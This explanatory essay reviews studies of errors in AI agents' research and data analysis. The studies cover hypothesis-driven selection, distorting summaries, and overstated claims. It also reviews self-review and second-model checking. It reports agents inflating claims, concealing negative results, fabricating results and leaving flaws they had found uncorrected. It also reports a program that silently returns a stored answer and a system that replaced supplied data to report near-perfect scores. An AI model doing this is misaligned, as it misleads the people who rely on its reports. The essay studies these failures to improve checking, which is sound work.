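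Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four analyst models, also audited the full record of each run. It checked for invented results, the wrong target quantity and unsuitable methods, and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher under the strongest request for support than under the sceptical instructions, by 34 percentage points on the television data and 66 on the programming data. Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible had little effect by comparison, so most of the increase came from the instruction to search.

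The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of runs with the first three kinds of instruction and 53% to 57% of runs instructed to search for support. These rejections narrowed the gap between the groups but did not eliminate it. An auditor checks each run on its own, and a run can be sound even if the agent would have reported something else had the numbers been different. On the television data, sound runs differed even in the direction of the effect they reported. A reviewer with only the final report would have less evidence than Bertran and colleagues' auditor, which could see the whole search in the record.

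The minimum-wage replays show this more clearly. A stronger model judged 98.5% of Luna's 2,983 analyses methodologically sound, but their p-values bunched just below 0.05. Luna was also at least twice as likely to choose a given measure of employment when that measure gave the most significant result. Each measure was defensible, and the selection was visible only across many runs.

Selection can also happen after the estimates have been calculated. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports a test in which two agents had to choose the defensible result closest to the hypothesis. Their estimates barely changed, but one agent reached more favourable verdicts from similar numbers. In one run it counted a p-value of 0.10 as support. The other agent more often used a rule of accepting the hypothesis if either of two estimates was significant, which makes a false positive more likely.

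Human analysts disagree in much the same way. When 29 teams analysed the football data for a study published in 2018, 20 found a significant bias and nine did not. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes a larger exercise. For each of 100 published studies, at least five analysts reanalysed one claim, and only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a set tolerance. Coordinating 29 human teams takes months, but one person can quickly run an agent 29 times and keep the run they like best.

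### What counts as a choice

Many of the choices that matter are small, and reports leave some of them out. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) extracted the decisions from the code of 204 of Bertran and colleagues' football analyses and 19 by human teams. They call a set of options a fork if a competent analyst could sensibly use only one of them in a script. For example, an analyst can drop players with no skin-tone rating or fill in the missing ratings, but not both. About 7% to 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report.

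Most forks came up in only a few analyses, but seventeen each came up in at least a quarter of them and split the analysts. The fork most strongly linked to the verdict was how to calculate the standard error, which measures the uncertainty around an estimate. That choice can turn a significant result into a non-significant one without changing the estimate, and few readers would think to question it. Together, the forks predicted the verdicts only moderately well, so much of the variation remained unexplained.

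Agents also make different choices when given the same instructions. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models write code to analyse government appointments in a Canadian province, ten times for each combination of settings. Estimates varied between identical runs, even with the models' randomness setting at zero. The estimates fell into clusters, probably because of different decisions about missing values, sorting and which files to include. Most runs found no significant relationship, but a few could have led to the opposite conclusion. Unlike agents, the models could not inspect and revise their output.

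The choice of language model can affect the conclusions even before the statistical analysis begins. Suppose the clinic's records include free-text notes on why patients missed appointments, and the agent has a language model sort the notes into "forgot" and "other reason", then uses the labels as data. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested 2,361 hypotheses on texts labelled by 18 models and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Missed effects were more common than false ones.

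Deliberate misuse would be easy, because for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt wording produced a significant result. The models are now old and newer ones probably label more accurately, but accuracy explained only a small part of the risk. The strongest predictor was how close the p-value was to 0.05. Replaying the agent could correct for picking the most convenient labels after seeing the results, but not for labels that were wrong from the start.

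### Reporting the whole distribution

Preregistration prevents selection by fixing the analysis in advance, but it gives up much of the flexibility that makes agents useful. Another approach, called multiverse reporting, is to let the agent try many analyses and report all of them. The usual format is a specification curve, a chart that orders the estimates from lowest to highest and shows below each one the choices that produced it.

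In the clinic example, the chart would show the physiotherapy result beside those of the other five departments and the overall comparison, which found almost no gap. One small p-value among six is much weaker evidence than a small p-value from a single test. The chart would also show whether the result depended on a particular choice, such as leaving out the cancelled appointments.

Bertran and colleagues suggest using the same approach to test published findings. They gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them make any choices it left open. The new estimates clustered around the team's original one, so the undocumented choices made little difference in this case. A wide spread would have shown that the documentation omitted important decisions.

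If 80% of runs support a hypothesis, that does not mean it has an 80% chance of being true, because the runs share the same data and often make the same choices. Keane's agent, for example, dropped the same 184 eyes in all six runs. Poor analyses can also widen the spread of results and make a solid finding look doubtful, so someone has to decide which analyses to include.

That decision can itself be biased if the person making it knows which analyses favour the hypothesis. Balaji and colleagues therefore designed their tool to show reviewers which forks account for most of the variation in the results, but not which way each option would push the answer. The instructions to the agents also affect the distribution, as the 34- to 66-point shifts show, so Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data.

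## Errors in the final summary and in the model's review of its own work

A chart of every reasonable analysis helps only the people who see it. The clinic's manager sees a sentence or two, so the agent has to leave out nearly everything the earlier stages produced. These omissions can change the manager's decision even if everything in the summary is true.

### How a summary can change a decision

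Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured how often this happens with company documents. They used 300 sections of quarterly filings, in which managers discuss their company's results, and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. GPT-5.4-mini condensed each document into bullet points less than a twentieth of its length. Two other models then judged whether the company's outlook was bearish, neutral or bullish, using either the full document or the summary.

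The judgement differed for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. Some of these differences would have arisen anyway, because a model does not always give the same answer twice. When the judging models read the full document again, their answers changed for 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the calls. A summary therefore changed the judgement more than four times as often as a second reading did.

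The summaries of filings mostly kept the headline results and lost the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. Such context made up 25% of the facts in the original filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Lee and colleagues then added some of the missing facts back to the summaries that had changed a judgement. Adding context restored the original judgement in 37% of these cases, compared with 16% to 19% for the same number of routine or random facts. Missing context was evidently part of the problem, though adding some of it back did not restore most of the original judgements.

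In its summary of the clinic analysis, the agent wrote that reminders prevent about one missed appointment for every 50 messages. It left out the uncertainty range, which runs from one for every 29 messages to one for every 167. A manager who pays for each message might decide differently after seeing that range.

When the researchers told the summarising model to keep the details that make each point interpretable, the share of changed judgements fell from 31.5% to 21.2% for the filings. For the calls, it fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%, which could be chance. They also tried a more elaborate method, in which an agent checked summaries by two models against the source and chose the better-supported one. The shares were then 19.5% for the filings and 19.9% for the calls, not clearly better than with the simple instruction. Allowing longer summaries did not solve the problem either.

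The study compared each judgement with the one made from the full document, not with the company's later performance, so a changed judgement is not always worse. In a commercial forecasting product, summaries chosen by the elaborate method predicted share returns slightly better than the full documents did, while ordinary summaries did worse. Both judges were small models, and human analysts might react differently to the same omissions.

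*Reading Is Not Using* (2026) describes a test in which a particular disclosure in a company filing influenced a model's decision. That influence disappeared when the model worked from its own section-by-section notes instead of the filing, even for filings short enough to fit in one section. An agent that writes its report from notes on its results rather than from the results runs the same risk.

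### Claims that grow in the write-up

Summaries also tend to make broader claims than their sources. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described whole categories without a quantity, put a finding in the present tense, or recommended an action. "Patients at this clinic who got a message missed 14% of their appointments" is narrow by this standard, while "Reminders reduce missed appointments" and "clinics should send reminders" are broad.

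Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When DeepSeek summarised the same abstracts, 46 of its summaries contained one, rising to 87 when the prompt explicitly told the model to avoid inaccuracies. The same instruction raised the number from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o but lowered it from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking for accuracy therefore doesn't reliably reduce broad conclusions, and with some models it increases them.

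Peters and Chin-Yee also had models summarise full medical articles that a medical journal's experts had already summarised. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Some broad conclusions are justified by the evidence, but the study checked only whether they went beyond the original wording. The models tested are also old now.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests one possible cause. The models it tested rated broad, unquantified scientific statements more highly than laypeople or scientists did. Published papers may also contribute. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of the same article. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claim tended to be stronger in the abstract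 and conclusion than in the discussion. A model that reads only abstracts would therefore start from an overstated version of the claim.

Newer systems still overstate their evidence. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion, one model searched the cited documents for support and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judging model then scored the mismatch between the conclusion and the evidence from 1 (none) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as material overstatement. On the largest set of questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research.

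These shares may be too high, because a human annotator who scored a sample of the conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. Still, the differences between systems are large, and the examples are easy to recognise. One report described three techniques that had each made a model more efficient to run in some settings, and concluded that combining them would keep even a huge model fast, though none of its cited sources had tested the combination.

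The agents had seldom read the documents they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and otherwise relied on short extracts from the search results, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had both models rewrite the reports, giving them the full documents, instructions to match each claim to the strength of the evidence, or both.

| What the model had | Overstated conclusions, GPT-5.6 Luna | Overstated conclusions, Claude Sonnet 5 |
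| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination worked much better than either change alone. A model given only an extract cannot restore a caveat from elsewhere in the document, however carefully it writes.

Accuracy also seems to fall when a report moves from stating individual findings to interpreting them together. Kosmos, a research system made by Edison Scientific, analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours, then writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a publication. In *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), scientists checked 102 statements from three of these reports. They could reproduce 85.5% of the statements about data analysis and found support for 82.1% of those about the literature, but only 57.9%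 of the statements that combined the two were accurate.

Judging from the percentages, only 19 statements were of the combined kind and 11 of those were accurate, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Even so, having a citation for every statement did not prevent errors in interpreting the findings. The developers ran this evaluation themselves. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an outside check of three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology, found that one held up well and another was indistinguishable from noise.

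A low error rate per statement can still leave many reports with an error. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four agents write 1,440 memos about companies and checked the 77,272 financial claims in them against official filings. Depending on the agent, the filings contradicted between 1.2% and 1.8% of the claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. The average memo contained about 54 claims. If errors had occurred independently, roughly 47% to 62% of the memos would have contained at least one, so the errors were probably somewhat concentrated in certain memos.

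### Flaws that agents find and leave in place

The model that wrote a draft can review it in the same run, before anyone else sees it. This self-review should catch some overstatements, since the results are still available. The most detailed evidence on how well it works comes from AutoResearchEval, Fei and colleagues' collection of 800 runs, which includes the slip-detection case.

They built 100 tasks from published research in seven scientific fields. Each agent received a description of what was already known and what remained unexplained, but not the published answer. Seventy tasks were open-ended, and the other thirty had a numerical target. Eight combinations of model and agent software each attempted every task once. Six ran in Claude Code, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other two were GPT-5 mini in Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's Gemini CLI.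 A run took 92 steps on average and ended with the agent reviewing its own report.

Experts read complete runs, including code, logs and data files, and grouped the failures they found until no new kinds appeared. This produced 45 failure patterns. Three experts then labelled 50 runs independently and refined the definitions over five rounds. In the last round, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

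An AI judge that could open the files and run code labelled all 800 runs. On the 50 runs that experts also labelled, it agreed with them 92.1% of the time about whether a pattern was present (kappa 0.75). The experts had also found about 85% of the failures it reported, and it missed about 19% of the failures they found. The experts had refined their definitions on those same runs, so agreement on the other 750 may be lower. The researchers did not report agreement for individual patterns, so each of the following rates is less precise than it appears.

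| Failure | Share of the 800 runs |
| --- | --- |
| The agent found a serious flaw in self-review and did not correct it | 82.5% |
| The report overclaimed and concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| The method did not support the conclusion | 77.5% |
| The code did not carry out the method described | 72.1% |
| The agent relied on circular validation or a shortcut | 69.0% |
| The agent left contradictory evidence unaddressed | 60.8% |

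Circular validation means testing a claim in a way that could not have contradicted it, as in the run that fitted its model to the four decomposition temperatures. Each rate is the share of runs in which the failure occurred at least once, so 78.1% is the share of runs with at least one inflated claim, not the share of claims that were inflated. The judge recorded 12,712 failures in total, or about 16 per run. Only 7.9% of them were crashes or other engineering problems.

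In one run, the agent tested whether a simple model could forecast the energy a building needs for heating and cooling better than a neural network. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But this showed only that the neural network's training had failed, because the network explained under 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that over 60% was typical.

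In its self-review, the agent wrote that the comparison was "almost certainly broken" and that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network, or compared the simple model with a forecast that repeats the last value, which would have taken one line of code. It did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4%. A reader who stops after the first lines, as the clinic's manager might, would see only a claim that the agent had already rejected.

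The 82.5% rate is less certain than most of the others in the table. Fei and colleagues are less confident in its group of patterns, because judging what an agent recognised is harder than finding a mismatch between two files. An agent that lists every conceivable weakness also gives the judge more chances to find one left uncorrected. But even if the true rate were far lower, a list of weaknesses at the end of a report would be poor evidence that the agent had dealt with them.

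The main improvement with better models was fewer made-up results. The judge found them in three of the 100 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of those by Qwen3.7-Max. Unsupported claims, however, were about equally common in all eight combinations. Fei and colleagues expect this to persist because the agents already have both the report and the files that contradict it, but are not required to compare the two.

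### Making the review change the report

Fei and colleagues say the flaws go uncorrected because a self-review is more text by the same model, and nothing in the system requires the agent to change its report in response. When reviewing the energy forecast, the agent could therefore call the main finding uninterpretable and leave the abstract unchanged.

They think outside enforcement could fix part of this. If an agent writes that its own result is uninterpretable, the software could block the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. The software could also compare the report with the run's files, checking that numbers in the abstract match the results table and that the methods described exist in the code. Catching shortcuts in the method would need a check that the agent does not control, since another score would only give it something else to optimise.

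Enforcement would not help with a hypothesis the agent never generated. If the clinic's agent never generates the hypothesis that receptionists chose whom to message, its files contain no objection for the software to act on. The researchers regard this as a limit of the models themselves.

They did not test any of these remedies. They conclude that the underlying weakness lies in the models, not in the software around them, because the same failures appeared in all eight combinations. This inference is weak because no model ran in more than one agent program, and none of the programs forced the agent to act on its review. The experiment therefore could not show how an agent would respond to being forced to do so. It might fix more of its flaws, or it might learn to write a milder review.

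AutoResearchEval also contrasts the agents with a human author, who it says would check the abstract against the table before submitting, but it had no human runs for comparison. The mismatched p-values found by Veldkamp and colleagues show that human authors often fail to do this check.

Some evidence suggests that enforcement works for claims that software can trace. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of the same name. While drafting a paper, the system attaches a source, such as a line in a log or a file of scores, to every factual claim. Automatic checks compare the claims with their sources, and a model rewrites or removes any claims that fail. The system releases the paper only when no serious violation remains.

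The researchers compared 15 papers by ScientistOne with 60 by four other systems. All five systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro and worked on the same five computing problems. When the researchers reran the code, ScientistOne's reported score was correct in all 12 papers they could test this way, compared with 5 to 11 of 12 for the other systems. The described method matched the code in 14 of ScientistOne's 15 papers, compared with 3 to 12 for the other systems.

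The comparison favours ScientistOne, because its developers also designed the audit and had to adapt the other systems to the tasks. ScientistOne also differs from those systems in many ways besides its checks. One of its papers still described an "LLM-guided evolutionary search" when the code followed fixed rules and never called a language model. Exaggerations such as "near-optimal" also got through, because there was no number to compare them with. The summary studies found this kind of overclaiming more often than any other error, so checking only the numbers would leave much of the problem in place.

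### What only the artifacts show

Many of these faults are invisible to someone who reads only the report. In one of Fei and colleagues' runs, the task was to search a large set of designs for the one that best protects a quantum computer against errors. The agent submitted a program that could run a real search, but only if the user switched on a setting. By default, it returned a stored answer. This was explained in the code comments, but a reader of the results would have assumed that they came from the search.

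Errors can also enter while the paper is being written, after the experiments have finished. Meng and colleagues found that seven of the 12 testable papers by The AI Scientist v2, a system from Sakana AI, reported a score that did not reproduce. In four of the seven, the writing model had received summaries from every experimental stage and took its score from a different version of the program than the one submitted. One paper reported 25.39 when the submitted version had scored 22.79. Another reported too low a score, so the mix-up did not always make the system look better.

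In AutoResearchClaw, another of the systems, the writing agent received a description of the experiments but not of how the program worked. From this it invented names for algorithms and explanations of them. Only 3 of the system's 15 papers described the method the code actually used.

Selection among results is even harder to see in a finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined this selection in The AI Scientist v2 and a second system, Agent Laboratory. Machine-learning researchers usually fit a model on training data, choose between versions using validation data, and use the test data once, at the end. If they instead choose the version with the best test score, that score is too high for the same reason the physiotherapy department's p-value was too low.

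The researchers took 20 projects from each system, each with five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Before the change, The AI Scientist v2 chose the top candidate in 82% of trials and never chose the bottom one. Afterwards, it chose the original top candidate in 31.5% of trials and the original bottom one in 49%. Agent Laboratory shifted less, but it still chose the original top candidate less often, in 43.5% of trials compared with 78.5% before. Both systems showed test scores to the component that picks the winner, so this flaw comes partly from their design and a developer could remove it.

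In another experiment, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so no method could reliably score above 80% or 70%. Four of the 20 runs by The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. The system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, and the papers did not always mention this. The researchers noticed because they knew the highest possible score, which an ordinary reader would not have known.

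Luo and colleagues then tested how much the logs and code help a reviewer. For each of four kinds of flaw, they assembled 200 cases, half of which contained the flaw, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for it. With only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. The share of flaws it found rose from 47% to 78%, and the share of sound cases it wrongly flagged fell from 44% to 30%.

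The researchers inserted some of the flaws by hand and edited the logs to match, and such flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. A newer model would probably do better in either condition. The false alarms also matter more in practice than in a test where half the cases are flawed. At these rates, more than three-quarters of the warnings would be wrong if only one project in ten had a flaw. But even a better reviewer could not recover information missing from the paper, such as the four experiments that the system ran but did not report.

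The judge in AutoResearchEval provides similar evidence. With access to the files, it reached a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a model that read only the transcript of each run in a single pass. The judge also had more detailed instructions, so file access may not explain the whole difference. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents a tool that runs a paper's code to check whether it produces what the paper claims.

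Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the full logs and code with any AI-generated paper. Code alone would not show which experiments an agent ran but did not report. Developers had released code for 83% of the 24 autonomous research systems covered by *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), but had released execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run for only 38%.

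## Checking by a second AI model

People who doubt an AI model's answer often ask another model. In Databox's *Using AI You Don’t Trust* (2026), a survey of just over 100 business users, this was the most common check, used by 37% in the past month. Only 23% had recalculated the numbers from the source data. The respondents also looked for three errors in an AI-written business summary shown beside the underlying data. Those who recalculate caught nearly three times as many errors as those who ask another AI. However, careful people may be more likely to recalculate, and the result favours a data product that Databox sells. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports the same habit among UK business leaders. In a survey by the research company GWI, 56% of them had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading.

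### What can differ between author and checker

A check by another AI can mean quite different things. At least five features of the check can vary:

| What can vary | In the clinic |
| --- | --- |
| The conversation | The checker reads the agent's whole conversation, or starts a new session with only the finished work |
| The model | The checker is the model that did the analysis, or one from another company |
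| The information | The checker gets only the report, or also the manager's question, the data file, the script and the log |
| The instruction | The checker has to say whether the report is sound, or has to refute the claim that reminders work |
| The power to block | The agent may ignore an objection, or the software holds the report back until the agent resolves it |

In fresh-context review, the checker works in a new conversation, so it doesn't see the reasoning that led the agent to its conclusion. If it is the same model, however, it has the same gaps in its knowledge. Cross-model review uses a different model, usually in a new conversation too. Neither method helps if the checker lacks the right information. In the clinic example, no model could tell from the report alone that one department types "Missed" with a capital letter.

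### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they miss exactly the same errors, both miss 30% and the second checker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

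Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If each checker misses 30% of errors, the share that both miss is 0.09 + 0.21ρ. This is 16.6% at a correlation of 0.36 and 14.5% at 0.26. In this example, better checkers would help more than less similar ones. If both miss rates fell to 20% and the correlation stayed at 0.36, both checkers would miss 9.8% of errors.

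A second checker also adds false alarms. Suppose each checker wrongly objects to 10% of sound analyses and misses 30% of errors, independently of the other. If either can block a report, together they block 19% of sound analyses. If both must object, they block only 1%, but an error gets through whenever either checker misses it, which happens 51% of the time.

For a larger panel that decides by vote, a standard formula estimates how many independent votes n correlated ones are worth:

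effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. However many judges are added, the number of effective votes can't exceed 1 divided by their average correlation, so at a correlation of 0.36 a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

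*SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judge configurations to check labels for products sold online. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family (one developer's line of related models) and at 0.34 between judges from different families. Adding a model from a new family therefore contributed more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel. The panel was still more accurate than any single judge.

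### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

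More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, the rate of agreement was about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, and more than five points higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy. Some of the agreement probably comes from the questions, since a plausible wrong option can mislead unrelated models, but the same option could also mislead a model used as a checker.

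The researchers also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grading model gave less accurate models too high a score, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also marked correct answers as wrong where its own were wrong, which gave more accurate models too low a score and means that a weak checker can make good work worse.

These figures cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often a second model fails to catch an error. Gorbett and colleagues came closer to measuring this by having 15 open models judge the same claims from five datasets and counting how often two models both accepted a false one. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way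 of extracting the models' verdicts it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets, so whether the checker comes from another family is a poor guide to how well a particular pair will do.

Disagreement between two models exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes. This figure and the shares of false claims come from simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity while the models' reasoning was switched off. Models that can reason and run code may share fewer errors.

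Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The method gives both models a claim and its opposite, for example that the clinic's script counts every missed appointment and that it leaves some out. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The method cannot detect the error if both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers look like correct ones.

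Models that discuss a question can come to agree without becoming more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly. Fifteen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.5 million answers. The researchers split each error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to the same question and a part that varies between those answers. Averaging N answers divides the variance of the varying part by N but does not reduce the shared part.

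About 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors was shared across its copies. Teams of 30 copies therefore had only 1.7% less error than a single copy. Without the shared part, they would have had 74% to 79% less. Combining different models of similar accuracy helped a little more, but none of the 4,928 combinations clearly beat a team of copies of the best model.

After three rounds of debate, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93%, but the error the models shared had hardly changed. In a follow-up experiment, models that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much as models that debated. The models were small and had no data to consult, so debate may work better when a model can point to a line of code or a row in a table.

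### What a different model adds

A different model is less likely than the original model to accept a wrong answer just because it resembles one of its own. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. The models checked their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. The researchers measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct.

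For example, suppose 70% of an agent's analyses are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 analyses, the checker accepts 63 correct ones and 9 wrong ones, so 87.5% of the accepted analyses are correct, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. If the checker reasons like the agent and accepts 60% of the wrong ones, the gain falls to 7.8 points.

Gains were generally largest when the checker came from a different model family, and they shrank as the two models' solutions grew more similar. The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own work. One likely reason is that they already check it while solving the problem. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their solutions.

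This result is compatible with Gorbett and colleagues' finding that using a model from a different family barely reduces shared errors. Lu and colleagues had models check each other's written solutions, while Gorbett and colleagues had models judge claims that none of them had written. Using a different model as the checker seems to reduce leniency towards familiar reasoning, but it does not remove a misconception that both models hold.

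Checkers also helped more on mathematics and logic problems than on questions of fact. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, but checking a fact takes roughly the same knowledge as recalling it. In the clinic analysis, a checker can easily add up the rows in a table, but judging whether receptionists might have chosen whom to message takes the same knowledge of clinics that the agent needed.

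The most direct test of pairing reviewers is a controlled experiment in Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 code modules, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. Reviewers then looked for the 150 errors in 900 sessions under ten conditions. Some sessions used Claude again, and others GPT-5.4 or one of two Gemini 2.5 models.

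| Two reviews, neither with access to the original conversation | Planted errors found |
| --- | --- |
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair did better by 14 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64, with 35 found by both, for a total of 85 different errors. Two independent reviewers with the same success rates would have found about 96, so Claude and GPT-5.4 tended to miss the same errors.

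However, GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. One GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews together. On the 29 pieces of work where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. A different model is also not necessarily a better checker. The weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work in the original conversation.

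Starting a new session made little difference by itself. Song scored reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were planted. Claude scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original conversation, a gap that could be due to chance. When it reviewed its work a second time in the same conversation, it scored 21.7%.

The experiment has serious weaknesses. Song worked alone and took the Claude reviews from earlier studies. Only transcriptions of those reviews survive. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, and describes the remaining Claude records as unverified. The three runs of the new-session review found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best run. Software matched findings to planted errors, partly by comparing keywords in Korean,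 and nobody checked the results by hand. The software may have undercounted Claude's findings because Claude wrote many of its reviews in English.

### False alarms

Some checkers miss few errors but reject a lot of correct work. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models descriptions of chip components and code meant to implement them. Each of the 114 designs had a correct version and a faulty one, and a model saw only one at a time. Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty versions, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

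If one analysis in ten were wrong, a checker with GPT-5.4's error rates on the chip code would raise about 26 false alarms per 100 analyses, and nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false. A checker with Claude Haiku 5.5's error rates would catch as many errors but raise fewer than two false alarms per 100 analyses.

Many of the false alarms arose because the models misapplied rules of the programming language or made up requirements. Asking the same model again did not help. When Mahmud took a majority vote over five reviews by one model, the five verdicts were identical for over 93% of items.

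Asking for the reasons before the verdict helped much more, raising accuracy by an average of eight points for three models that had given many false alarms. Telling these models to trace the logic step by step but still give the verdict first made their answers three times as long without improving accuracy. With both changes, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Once a model has written "buggy", it seldom changes its verdict, even if the explanation that follows contradicts it.

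Experiments with planted errors can also make checkers look better than they are. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud compared real faults with artificial ones made by changing a single operation in correct code. Across the 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults but 9 of 504 artificial ones. Song's planted errors were of a different kind, but they too may have been easier to find than an agent's natural mistakes.

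The reliability of an AI reviewer's objection depends partly on its subject. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a test in which AI reviewers looked for errors in scientific papers, including 15 clean papers each from astrophysics and machine learning. For most systems, a panel judged fewer than 10% of the objections to the clean papers to be false. But for the leading systems, it judged 30% of mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning to be false, compared with 3% of general objections. Someone who receives a mathematical objection should probably redo the calculation before changing anything.

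A checker from another company may also raise false alarms because of gaps in its own knowledge. Song counted 1,995 findings by GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models that matched no planted error, and classified 187 of them as this kind of mistake. Most of the 187 were claims that a feature or tool in Claude's work did not exist.

### Telling the checker to refute

A checker that only has to say whether a report is sound may approve it too easily. One remedy is to tell it to refute the report. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, used this approach to filter reports of software defects by AI agents. Some reviewers had to disprove each report, while other agents argued that the defect was real. Most of these reviewers saw only the claim, so that the argument for it could not sway them. In the first round, a report survived only if the agent defending it made a plausible case and no reviewer refuted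 it with evidence from the code.

The process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 reports. This figure does not measure how accurate the rejections were, and at least one defect that the reviewers unanimously rejected later proved real. In another case, ten reviewers unanimously confirmed a security flaw that did not exist, and only a test on the actual software disproved it. After that, Agarwal required a practical test before reporting a defect.

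Critics from another model family rejected about five reports that had survived the earlier rounds, roughly 3% of all rejections. Agarwal worked alone, changed the rules along the way and did not test the process with any part removed, so it is unclear how much the instruction to refute contributed.

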